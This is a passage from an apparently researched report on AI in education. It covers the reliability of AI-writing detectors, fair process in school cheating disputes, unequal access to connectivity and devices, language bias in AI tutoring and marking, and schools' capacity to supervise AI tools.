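| AI-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
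| 100 in 1,000 | 1% | 80 | 9 | 10% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 5% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 38% |
| 20 in 1,000 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |

When fewer pupils cheat, the number of wrong flags hardly changes but the number of correct ones falls sharply. Flags are therefore least reliable in the most honest classes. A teacher seldom knows what share of her pupils' essays AI wrote, so she can't work out the last column from a supplier's error rates. The weight a flag deserves also depends on what she knows about the pupil. If Ruth has been writing well in class about the same book, the flag deserves less weight because AI-written work is probably rare among essays like hers.

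The risk also builds up over a year. If an honest pupil hands in 20 essays and each has a 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may well not be. If a detector reacts to something in the way a particular pupil writes, it will flag her honest work several times, while most honest pupils will never get a flag. The second flag could be the same mistake again, though her teacher would naturally see it as confirming the first.

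### Accuracy in recent tests

The best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, at least when it is published prose. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on human writing from before 2020. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages by well-known writers from before ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) included research abstracts from 2013–15, and *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used a public benchmark of human texts.

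| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages, from novels to restaurant reviews | Pangram 0–0.8%, GPTZero 0–2.4%, Originality.ai 0–2.2%, RoBERTa 31–78%, depending on the kind of text |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages of about 500 words | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | 200 texts, including news articles and Reddit posts | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% |

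Epoch AI's three detectors also caught at least 99% of passages that current LLMs wrote from a simple prompt. But people can alter AI-written text to evade detectors, so a low score doesn't show that a pupil wrote the work.

A detector with a measured false positive rate of 0% can still make mistakes. If its true rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting all 495 of Epoch AI's human passages right, and it would wrongly flag about five of the 900 human-written essays in the example above. Jabarian and Imas also chose the best cut-off for each kind of text after seeing the results, which a school can't do.

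None of these four tests used pupils' essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closer because it used real application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these "AI". However, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower-confidence results. A school that treats every "mixed" verdict as a flag is in effect using a much less accurate detector than the headline tests measured.

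Free detectors can be far less accurate. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four of them on test essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12. Even the most accurate, Desklib, failed to recognise about 16% of girls' essays and 15% of boys' as human. A teacher who uses whatever detector she finds online has no good reason to expect Pangram's results.

Hao warns that detectors' accuracy drops sharply on short answers, which don't contain enough evidence of style, and that most detectors perform poorly on text that a person and an AI wrote together.

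This second problem is likely to be common in schools. Karr and colleagues asked an LLM to improve the prose of human-written abstracts, then ran the edited versions through two detectors. GPTZero flagged 38% of those from 2013–15 and 49% of those from 2023–25, while Pangram flagged 64% and 80% respectively. The instructions asked for more than grammar corrections, so the figures don't measure how often detectors would flag text corrected by a spelling checker. They do show how a teacher could mistake correctly detected AI editing for cheating.

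### Second-language writers and disabled pupils

The best-known evidence of bias is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from the TOEFL English test. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none of those by American 8th-grade pupils. People writing in a second language often use a narrower range of words, which lowers perplexity and makes their writing look more like an LLM's.

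That finding is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned a small set of essays and early detectors. Hao cites two later studies with much more data, in which carefully developed detectors did not necessarily disadvantage non-native writers. Hao co-wrote both studies and works for ETS, a testing organisation. Also, developers can tailor a detector to a single test much more closely than to all the homework a school sets.

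*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company in 2018–22. One detector flagged every manuscript as AI-written and another flagged almost none. Professional editing by native speakers raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't directly measure bias against non-native writers, but it shows that their results can depend heavily on which detector is used.

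In tests by Basu and colleagues, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of essays by pupils still learning English and 15% of those by other pupils. A school with many English learners could reasonably ask a supplier for this comparison before buying a detector. Pupils may also be flagged after using AI to correct their English. NPR spoke to an Ohio pupil whose first language is Mandarin and whose essay GPTZero had flagged. He said he had written it himself and used Grammarly, an AI writing assistant, only to clean it up.

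Evidence on disabled pupils is thinner. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared Reddit posts in forums for autistic people with posts in general forums. When all the posts were cut to 300 words, an OpenAI detector flagged 1.7% of those from the autism forums and 1.2% of those from the general forums. The gap is statistically significant but amounts to five posts in a thousand. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only guess who was autistic from where people posted.

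Basu and colleagues tested four detectors on essays by pupils with and without a recorded disability. One of them, Desklib, wrongly flagged 19% of disabled pupils' essays and 16% of other pupils'. A second had a much larger gap in the same direction, a third had almost none, and the fourth did better on disabled pupils' essays. Neither study included Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, so a school that uses one of these can't tell from them whether its detector is fair to disabled pupils.

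### Fair process in three disputes

Suppose Ruth's teacher wants to pursue a cheating case based on the detector's 80% score. The school should have told Ruth what it counts as cheating before she started writing. She should see the evidence against her, including which detector the teacher used and what its percentage means. She needs time to answer and, because she is fourteen, an adult to help her. The person who decides should weigh her answer and other evidence as well as the score. If the decision goes against her, someone who had no part in it should hear her appeal.

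Many schools appear to lack a policy on cheating with AI, and pupils disagree about what counts as cheating. In surveys by RAND, an American research organisation, only 34% of teachers reported policies on academic integrity and AI, according to eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026). In a later RAND survey, only 45% of students thought it was cheating to get direct answers to homework from AI, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

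In December 2023, Hingham High School in Massachusetts found that two pupils had used AI to write part of a history project about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Three AI detectors had flagged the project, but the teacher had much more evidence than that. Fisher Phillips' *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case* reports that, according to the revision history, one pupil spent less than an hour on the work, while others had spent seven to nine hours on similar assignments. The project also cited books that do not exist, including one by "Jane Doe". The pupil got zero for parts of the project and a Saturday detention, but was allowed to redo the project.

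His parents sued, arguing that the school's handbook did not mention AI. But according to Goldman, in *High School Can Discipline Student for Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, the school had given pupils written expectations about AI and allowed them to use it on this project to brainstorm and look for sources. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the federal judge, Levenson (2024), refused to make the school change the grade while the case continued. He saw no sign that the teachers had been "hasty", according to The 74's *Judge rebuffs family's bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024). But the school had barred the pupil from an honour society that had admitted seven others with integrity violations, and it reversed that decision only after the lawsuit.

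In September 2025 a teacher at a Maryland high school sent a 17-year-old student a screenshot from an AI detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI in a piece about the music she listens to. She denied it in a message on the school's online platform and asked for a check with another detector. She got no reply, and the teacher lowered her grade. Her mother told NPR that when she met the teacher in mid-November, the teacher said they had never seen the message, and that after the meeting the teacher no longer believed the girl had used AI.

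The pupil did see the evidence, but a figure of 31% is hardly evidence of cheating. If anything, it means that the text is more likely to be human-written. She could answer only after the penalty, in a message that the teacher apparently didn't read. The district sensibly advised staff during training not to rely on detectors, but this teacher had used one independently. The advice did not protect the pupil, because nobody had to approve the penalty or check what it was based on.

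The third dispute arose at Adelphi University in New York State, which found that Orion Newby, a first-year student on its programme for students with autism and related disorders, had used AI to write a history essay. Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that rated the essay as human-written. The academic integrity officer who found against him also rejected his appeal. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) adds that he did not get the adviser that the university's code promised him.

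In January 2026 a state judge called the finding against Newby and the rejection of his appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The accusing professor had believed that the integrity office would evaluate the matter independently, but when Newby tried to appeal, the office replied that a faculty group had already accepted the professor's evidence. Several people handled the case, but apparently none of them weighed Newby's evidence against the detector's score.

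The two favourable results did not prove that Newby wrote the essay, since detectors often disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a check on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of them. A contrary result is a good reason to look for other evidence, but no one can settle the question by running more detectors until one gives the answer they want.

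A decision-maker can test a case by ignoring the detector score and asking whether the remaining evidence would support the accusation. It would at Hingham, but in Maryland there was apparently no other evidence. At Adelphi, the court found no valid basis for the decision even with the score.

Few pupils can count on a judge to apply such a test. American courts generally defer to schools on grades unless a school has taken nonacademic factors into account (Walsh, 2026, *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades*). Adelphi lost partly because it broke its own written code. Most pupils can realistically appeal only within their school, so it matters a great deal who hears the appeal.

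### Ofqual's letter and the fear of accusation

In England the penalties can be much heavier than a detention. Ofqual wrote to the exam boards on 2 March 2026 that students lost an entire GCSE or A level in 1,125 cases in 2025, and lost marks in nearly 2,000. GCSEs are the exams that most pupils in England take at sixteen. These figures cover malpractice of every kind. Almost half of the roughly 5,000 cases reported each year involve phones or other devices in exam halls.

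The letter gives no figure for AI misuse. It describes the number of detected cases as "relatively low" but notes significant concern among teachers about how much misuse there actually is. The count could be low because few pupils cheat or because schools catch few of those who do. Until that is known, nobody can say which row of the base-rate table is closest to English coursework.

Ofqual asked the boards to authenticate coursework more rigorously, strengthen detection and deterrence, and use their sanctions fully. Its head, Ian Bauckham, had told MPs in January that he was most worried about A-level history and English, where extended coursework can count for up to 20% of the qualification. According to Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he suggested that teachers could sign detailed statements about how pupils had done the work, or that pupils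 could present the same material in another format, but he did not think either would remove the risk. Pressure to detect more cases and punish them more harshly makes each wrong flag more dangerous, although Ofqual advised the following month that detection software should not settle a case by itself.

Half of American students worry about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat, according to RAND's 2024–25 surveys of more than 16,000 students, parents and educators (Route Fifty, *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds*, 2025). The figure does not measure how often accusations are false, but the worry itself affects honest pupils. The pupil in Maryland now puts every assignment through several detectors before handing it in and rewrites any sentence they highlight, although she wrote it herself. This adds about half an hour to each assignment and presumably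 teaches her to write for the software.

### Drafts, conversations and supervised writing

A school has other ways to find out who wrote a piece of work, but none is quick, and each is harder on some pupils than others.

| | What it can show | What it leaves open | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version history | How long the pupil worked and how the text developed | Where the words and ideas came from | Pupils who write on paper, work offline or share a device |
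| A conversation about the work | Whether the pupil understands it and can explain her choices | Who chose the wording | The teacher, and pupils who are anxious or find speaking hard |
| Supervised writing | That the pupil wrote this text, and how well she writes alone | Who wrote the earlier essay | Slow writers, pupils who need assistive technology, and everyone who loses lesson time |

Version history was probably the most useful evidence at Hingham, but it can mislead. Suppose Ruth wrote her coursework by hand and typed it up in 25 minutes. The file would show a finished essay appearing quickly with few changes, much as if she had copied it from a chatbot. She could explain this by showing her handwritten pages, if she had kept them. Schools that want to use drafts as evidence should therefore tell pupils, before the work starts, to keep them. Software that records every keystroke gives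 stronger evidence, and Hao recommends it for formal tests, but it would be a lot of surveillance for ordinary homework.

The most natural thing for a teacher to try is talking to the pupil. She can ask Ruth why she chose a quotation, or what she cut from an earlier version. A pupil who can't explain her argument may not have written it, or she may have written it three weeks ago and be terrified. A pupil who had an AI write the essay could also study it carefully enough to explain it. The teacher learns most if she routinely talks to several pupils about their work, because then the conversation isn't an accusation and she has something to compare Ruth's answers with.

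NPR reports that John Grady, an English teacher in Ohio, combines these methods. He runs every essay through GPTZero and looks further if the score is above 50%. He then checks the revision history, and if the pupil made few edits and spent little time writing, he asks the pupil to explain. He says about three-quarters of those who used AI admit it, and they rewrite the essay for less credit. This order is sensible because a pupil with a convincing revision history is never accused. An admission is imperfect evidence, though, because a frightened pupil might accept a rewrite to end the conversation.

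In the example with 10% AI-written essays and a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags 125 essays. At 15 minutes each, following them up takes about 31 hours, including more than 11 hours spent on pupils who did nothing wrong.

Supervised writing avoids most of these disputes, because the teacher sees the pupil write. Hao suggests setting some work in class and some at home and comparing the two. A big difference is worth asking about, but it doesn't prove cheating, since many pupils write better with time, books and a quiet room. A school that moves all its writing into the classroom stops assessing whether pupils can research and redraft a long piece over several weeks, which is the main reason to set coursework.

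### Keeping detectors or dropping them

Hao argues against banning detectors and compares them to cars, which governments regulate despite accidents. The comparison has some force now that the best products make few errors on human writing. Teachers who give up detectors will still suspect pupils, and there is no published figure for how often such suspicions are wrong. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI on an assignment, and the share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. The figures don't separate accusations based on detectors from those based on instinct, but they give reason to doubt that instinct alone would be fairer. Undetected cheating also harms pupils who did their own work, especially where marks affect university places.

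Broward County in Florida, one of the largest American school districts, pays more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin, which it describes as a way to start conversations, not as a basis for grades. Turnitin also warns that its score should not be the only basis for action against a student, and the head of GPTZero told NPR that the tool should not be "the final smoking gun".

Critics reply that a score cannot play even this modest role properly. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argues that a score, unlike a plagiarism match, comes with nothing anyone can check. Detectors have since become more accurate, which makes their scores more trustworthy on average, but Ruth still has nothing to rebut. Teachers are also subject to automation bias. A teacher who has seen "80%" on the screen may take an ordinary hesitation in the conversation as a sign of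 guilt, and then sincerely believe that the conversation confirmed the score. A teacher could reduce this risk by reading the essay and its version history first and running the detector only if something seems wrong. That would also raise the share of AI-written essays among those tested, so a flag would be more likely to be correct.

Another objection is that as more pupils use AI for legitimate help with spelling, translation or planning, knowing that AI affected the wording is weaker evidence that they broke a rule. Karr and colleagues call a detector's score weak evidence, but still allow its use alongside drafts, disclosed AI use and the writer's own explanation.

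A school can reasonably keep a detector if it has chosen one with a low false positive rate on writing like its pupils', and has clear rules and enough staff time to investigate each flag before anyone mentions a penalty. A school without that time would do better to drop the detector and put the money and hours into supervised writing, because its teachers would otherwise have a list of flagged pupils and no practical way to find out which of them had cheated.

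## Electricity, internet, devices and language

Ruth's school has power all day, a fast connection and enough devices for a class. Pupils at many other schools cannot use an AI tutor, even if someone could supervise it well. Access requires electricity, an internet connection, a device, a price the school or family can pay, and a tool that works in the pupil's language and fits the curriculum. A school that lacks any one of these is excluded. For example, solar panels, thirty tablets and free data are of little use for learning algebra if the tutor explains it badly in Telugu, an Indian language with nearly 100 million speakers.

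If each link held in 80% of schools, and the breaks had nothing to do with each other, only a third of schools would have the whole chain:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Gaps in access cluster in the same schools. A school without electricity usually lacks internet too, so more schools have everything, and more have almost nothing, than if the gaps occurred independently.

An AI tutor needs devices for pupils and usually a connection throughout the lesson. To use an AI marking tool, a teacher can photograph thirty answers on her own phone and send them in the evening from wherever she gets a signal. AI marking could therefore reach poor schools well before AI tutoring does.

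### Schools and homes without a connection

More than a fifth of the world's primary schools have no electricity, and fewer than half have internet access or computers, according to the 2026 figures in the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*. In the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, more than half of primary schools lack electricity and about three-quarters lack computers and internet. At most about a quarter of primary schools there could therefore run an online tutor on school computers, even if price and language were not obstacles. But since 2015, access to electricity, computers and internet has risen worldwide by about ten percentage points each, and access to electricity in the primary schools of Central and Southern Asia has risen by more than 30.

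Homes do not make up for this. About 2 billion people are offline, according to ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies. Worldwide, 82% of people in towns and cities use the internet and 63% of those in rural areas. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. The regional figures in ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) are a year older: 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia-Pacific and between 88% and 93% elsewhere. (That edition put low-income countries at only 23%. ITU revises its estimates each year, so the rise to 32% probably isn't all real growth.)

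Rural pupils in poor countries have the worst access. ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025) reports that city-dwellers in Africa are 2.6 times as likely to be online as rural people, and that only 14% of rural people in low-income countries are online. Older UNICEF data, cited in foraus' *Giga Knowledge Spark 1* (2025), show a similar gap among children: 58% of those in the richest households have internet at home, compared with 16% in the poorest.

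Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile signal. ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. In Africa, 4G coverage has reached 83%, yet 64% of people remain offline despite mobile broadband access, according to *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026), an account of figures from the mobile operators' trade body.

A lack of devices is one reason for unequal access to AI. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Smartphones are also getting more expensive. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, blames component costs and warns that they could widen the digital divide, according to Pham, in *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could widen global AI divide*. The research firm Omdia expects higher prices to shrink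 the African smartphone market by 26% in 2026, as O'Grady reports in *Why are smartphone sales declining in Africa?*

### The price of data

ITU measures affordability as the price of a basic monthly plan divided by average income per person. The usual target is 2% or less. The African figures below come from a regional ITU paper, and the European ones from ITU's *Measuring digital development*.

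| | Mobile data | Fixed broadband |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2026 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Africa, 2024 | 4.2% | 15% |
| Europe, 2024 | under 0.5% | 1.1% |

In the least developed countries, mobile data still costs 6.1% of average income in 2026. Subscribers in low-income countries spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile data as subscribers in rich countries do, according to ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025).

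In nine out of ten low-income countries, 5 GB of mobile data a month costs more than 10% of average income, ITU (2025) calculates. This average understates the burden on the poorest 40% of earners, for whom the data costs about 20% of their income. In sub-Saharan Africa, poor electricity supply raises the price of data because mobile operators often have to run their equipment on diesel generators (ITU, 2025).

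### One class on a slow connection

Official statistics usually record only whether a school is connected, which reveals little about whether thirty pupils can use the connection at once. Giga, a programme run by UNICEF and ITU to connect every school, had mapped more than 2.1 million schools by December 2024 but was monitoring the live connection of only 94,100, fewer than one in twenty.

Suppose that a school's connection delivers 2 megabits per second in both directions, and that one class of thirty has it to itself. Each pupil has a tablet. Opening the tutor downloads 5 megabytes per pupil, each typed message and reply together take 20 kilobytes, and a photograph of a pupil's working takes 2 megabytes. A byte is eight bits, so the times are:

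opening the tutor: 30 × 5 × 8 / 2 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

sending one photograph each: 30 × 2 × 8 / 2 = 240 seconds, or 4 minutes

By contrast, if every pupil types one message a minute, the class uses only about 0.08 megabits per second, or 4% of the capacity. A connection can therefore be much too slow for photographs and long downloads but still fast enough for a text conversation. A tutor whose software is already on the tablets would save the class ten minutes of a forty-minute lesson, or thirty minutes if two other classes log on at the same time.

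Each half-hour session uses about 228 MB, including one photograph per pupil. A session every school day would use about 4.6 GB a month, nearly all of a 5 GB plan. In a country where that plan costs 10% of average income, sharing it across the class would cost a third of 1% of average income per pupil, while a family buying its own plan would pay the full 10%. Buying data through the school is therefore much cheaper, even though each class would need its own plan.

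Now suppose that the connection is excellent but there are only five tablets. If handing them out and logging in takes five minutes of the forty, each pupil gets:

35 × 5 / 30 ≈ 5.8 minutes

That is long enough for about one supervised conversation like those in the LearnLM simulation.

The teacher could instead have six pupils share each tablet for the whole lesson. They would get more time and might learn from arguing about the answer, but the log would record six children as one, so a dashboard could show that a pupil was stuck but not which one. If a pupil typed that she was being hurt at home, the alert would identify only the tablet. Separate log-ins fix this only if pupils remember to switch accounts whenever the tablet changes hands.

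### AI tutoring and marking in other languages

Much of the text that LLMs learn from is in English. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters for teaching by giving popular LLMs the same tasks in seven languages. In one task, the model was given a pupil's wrong answer to a mathematics question and chose the misconception behind it from four options. In another, it chose the right feedback. It also tutored a weaker LLM playing the pupil, and scored well if it led the "pupil" to the answer without revealing it. The table shows the average score across these tasks and models for each language, beside that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

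| Language | Average score | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70.9% | 42.8% |
| Ukrainian | 67.8% | 0.62% |
| Arabic | 67.4% | 0.68% |
| Farsi | 66.2% | 0.74% |
| Hindi | 63.1% | 0.20% |
| Czech | 55.3% | 0.10% |
| Telugu | 49.7% | 0.02% |

The 21-point gap between English and Telugu is large, but part of it comes from the questions, which were machine-translated and sometimes harder to follow than the English. Two weaker models also account for most of the poor result in Telugu. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored not far below their English results in other languages. Both are now old, and current models may have narrowed the gap further. Gupta and colleagues' advice still applies: schools should test a tool on their own task in their own language, which takes little effort.

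The Czech result shows why a fluent model may still not suit a classroom. The AI tutors switched between formal and informal styles so often that it was distracting. Czech teachers speak to pupils in a particular way that probably seldom appears online. A tutor can also fail to match the curriculum, for example by teaching long division with a method that the pupil's textbook doesn't use.

The researchers also found that instructions in the pupil's language seldom worked better than instructions in English. Developers may well conclude that they can write a tutor's hidden instructions once, in English. A teacher who doesn't read English would then be unable to check what limits the developer set.

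When marking, AI can err in the opposite direction. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, had AI models score identical content in 23 languages, using professional human translations. On a 1-to-5 scale, average scores were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher in the most generously scored languages, such as Hindi and Hebrew, than in the most harshly scored, such as Italian and French. Two newer models showed gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points. The texts were chatbot answers, not schoolwork, so the gap may differ in size for essays.

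Models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, although this explains only part of the pattern. A pupil writing in Hindi might therefore get a higher mark than the work deserves because the model assesses Hindi poorly, and few pupils would appeal against a mark that is too high.

The usual accuracy tests would not detect this problem either. When the models chose the better of two answers in the same language, they were right more than 90% of the time. But with a single pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A country that examines pupils in two languages could therefore miss the problem if it tests the AI separately in each. Setting a different pass mark for each language would help, but the software must then identify the language, and pupils in multilingual classrooms often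 mix languages. When Zhou and colleagues mixed English and Hindi in the same text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the texts as English.

AI marking may be feasible even in a language with few speakers. Estonian has about 900,000 native speakers, and *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested LLMs on Estonia's national school-leaving essays. The models received only the rubric and the essay, with no marked examples, and the paper concluded that existing technology could feasibly automate the marking. Estonia already had digital exams and a structured rubric. A country with far more speakers but handwritten exams and no archive of marked scripts to test against could find AI marking much harder to introduce.

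### Home access and paid accounts in rich countries

In rich countries nearly every school is online, and gaps in access tend to be at home. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults in households earning under $30,000 a year had home broadband, compared with 95% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. A pupil without home broadband can often use an AI tutor on a phone, but it is slow to read long explanations or redraft an essay on a small screen.

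Use of AI differs less than this. Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers found that 62% of those in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those in poorer households. These figures do not show which version of ChatGPT the teenagers used.

The big AI companies offer free versions, usually with tighter limits on the strongest models and on how many files or images a user can send. A pupil with a free account may run out of messages halfway through a problem, or get a weaker model for the rest of the evening. A basic subscription often costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is 0.8% of an income of $30,000 and 0.2% of an income of $120,000.

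How much the paid version helps is less obvious. A stronger model can write a better essay, so it may raise the marks of pupils who let it do their coursework. They won't necessarily learn more, since Bastani and colleagues found that better work with the plain chatbot didn't mean more learning. Paid accounts could widen the gap in coursework marks more than the gap in knowledge, which would still be unfair if the marks count.

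When pupils use a personal account, paid or free, the school also gets no log and no alerts. A school that gives everyone the same tool through school accounts narrows the gap in quality and lets teachers see how pupils used it, but pupils can still use a better tool at home. Wealthier pupils may end up with the best AI and the least supervision from their teachers, though some will have parents who supervise them.

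### Connecting schools and supplying power

GovTech's *Sans Safeguards, AI in Education Risks Deepening Inequality* reports that UNESCO has proposed subsidies, free devices, public learning platforms and zero-rated data, meaning data for education that users don't pay for. Zero-rating doesn't help children without devices, but it can make oversight easier. If only approved platforms are free, pupils have a strong reason to use tools whose logs the school or ministry can obtain.

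Connecting schools is the most complete remedy and the most expensive. Horizons' *Funding Internet connections for schools* reports that ITU's head has said giving every school at least 20 megabits per second would cost a minimum of $400 billion. SWI swissinfo.ch's *How the UN plans to connect every school to the internet* puts the number of schools at about six million, nearly half of them unconnected in 2024. The $400 billion would therefore average about $67,000 per school, or about $133,000 if it all went to the unconnected half. The actual cost per school varies enormously with terrain, distance to the nearest fibre-optic cable and whether the school has electricity.

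Giga itself has made slow progress. It reports that it and its partners have connected 5,561 schools since 2019, about one for every 540 that lacked a connection in 2024, though governments and companies connect many others. AI tutoring alone could hardly justify the expense, since UNESCO found "little evidence" for the wide use of AI tools in classrooms. A better argument for connecting schools is that they can also use the internet for lesson materials, administration and contact with the outside world.

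With a reliable connection, logs and alerts reach staff as they would in Ruth's school. If the connection fails just after a pupil has typed that she is in danger, the tutor stops replying and the alert may never leave the tablet. The software should store the alert and send it when the connection returns, and should immediately show the pupil a message telling her to find an adult now.

Solar power is cheap by comparison. Thirty tablets with 20-watt-hour batteries need 600 watt-hours for a full charge, and a 10-watt router running for six hours needs 60 more. A 200-watt panel with five hours of good sun, losing 30% along the way, supplies:

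200 × 5 × 0.7 = 700 watt-hours

One large solar panel and a battery could just about run a class set of devices. The equipment would probably cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars, plus a new battery every few years, which budgets often omit. Panels on the school roof won't keep the school online if the nearest phone mast loses power. When the school's own battery runs low, the router and the teacher's device should stay on longest. Otherwise pupils may carry on talking to an AI tutor on charged tablets after the teacher's dashboard has shut off.

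### Text messages and offline models

A tutor that works by text message doesn't require the pupil to have a smartphone or internet connection, but the texts cost money. The minimal phone plan that ITU prices, with about two minutes of calls a day and one text every weekday (about 20 a month), cost 3.4% of average income in Africa in 2024. A typical LearnLM session has eight turns, half of them the pupil's. If a conversation by text also takes four messages from the pupil, the plan covers five conversations a month. Any serious programme would have to pay for the messages itself.

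Text messages cannot show diagrams, and a single message holds 160 characters in the basic Latin alphabet but only 70 in scripts such as those used for Hindi and Amharic. The pupils with the weakest AI support in their language therefore also get the shortest explanations.

A tutor that works by text message can be supervised even where teachers have no internet. The service's computer handles every message, so it can keep a complete log and could text teachers a weekly summary. But families often share a phone, which makes it hard to know who wrote each message. Sharing also makes it dangerous for a child to report abuse at home, because if the tutor texts back a helpline number, the abuser may be the first to read it. A tutor on a shared phone needs a safer procedure, such as alerting a trained adult who can speak to the child at school.

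A model that runs on the device itself avoids data charges altogether. The main limit is memory. An LLM's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the space they take up is roughly:

memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Gayed trained a version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters to mark English essays. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, far too much for a cheap phone with 4 gigabytes of memory. A model with 2 billion parameters would fit because it needs only 1 gigabyte, but small models generally make more mistakes, and probably even more in languages with little training text. In an earlier test on 360 essays, the larger model agreed well with human markers, with a kappa of 0.83. A school with one powerful computer could therefore mark English essays offline to a respectable standard, although that computer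 would cost far more than a phone.

What the teacher can see also depends on where the model runs. If it runs on thirty separate phones, the logs stay on those phones and alerts reach nobody until a phone connects. Such a product could not alert staff promptly, as England's safety standards call for. If the model runs on one computer in the school, pupils' tablets can reach it over local Wi-Fi without internet. The teacher then has a full log and a live dashboard, and an alert can reach any colleague in the building, though not a safeguarding team in the district office. This arrangement is much better for supervision and may be worth the cost of the computer.

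Even then, a developer's correction doesn't take effect until somebody installs it. A district could send somebody once a month with a memory stick to install the update and collect the logs.

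## Unequal capacity of schools to supervise AI

Schools with the same marking tool and equally good internet connections may not be equally able to supervise the tool. One school may have tested it before buying it and have teachers who know when to overrule it and have time to do so, while in another, three teachers found it online and use it without the head's knowledge. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) distinguishes between using AI and integrating it, which means building policies, training, guidance and routines around it. Its survey of American principals suggests that nearly every school now has teachers who use AI, but that integration lags behind and is slightly weaker in schools with poorer pupils.

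### A survey of 1,254 principals

Campos and Singleton invited principals from about 73,000 public and private schools to take part between December 2025 and February 2026, and 1,254 did. According to these principals, teachers were using generative AI in 6% of schools in June 2022 and in 90% by June 2025. By then, only about 64% of schools had given staff training on it, so at least 26% had teachers using AI but no staff training. Most schools (58%) had no written policy on generative AI. The 76% of schools without a licence for an AI tutor probably had pupils who, if they used one, had found it themselves.

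To compare schools, Campos and Singleton built an index of integration from seven parts, which all count equally:

| Part | What raises a school's score |
|---|---|
| Written policy | Having one, and more if it covers at least three of five listed topics |
| Pupils' use | Actively encouraging it, with clear rules |
| Teachers' use | Starting earlier, between 2022 and 2025 |
| Principal's own use | Using AI for more of four administrative tasks |
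| Plans | Expecting extensive or routine use within three years |
| AI tutoring | Having a licence or contract |
| Training | Having trained staff by June 2025, and more if the training met a further test |

(The paper describes the further test for training in two ways. In one place the principal had to think the training effective, and in another at least a quarter of teaching staff had to have done two hours of it.)

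Much of this score measures a school's enthusiasm for AI. A school scores higher if its principal writes newsletters with ChatGPT, and lower if it considers AI tutors carefully and decides against them. Campos and Singleton partly answer this objection by repeating the analysis with only policy, training and tutoring licences, and they report that the gaps between schools remain. But the five policy topics are data privacy, academic honesty, special education, accessibility and content filtering, so a school can get full marks for policy without anyone checking the AI's marking. A high score shows only that a school has organised its use of AI, not that its teachers catch errors.

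### The gap between richer and poorer schools

Campos and Singleton measure the gaps in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely schools vary around the average. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged scores 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower on the index. The figure depends on whether they measure disadvantage by test scores, neighbourhood income or the share of pupils who qualify for free or cheaper school lunches.

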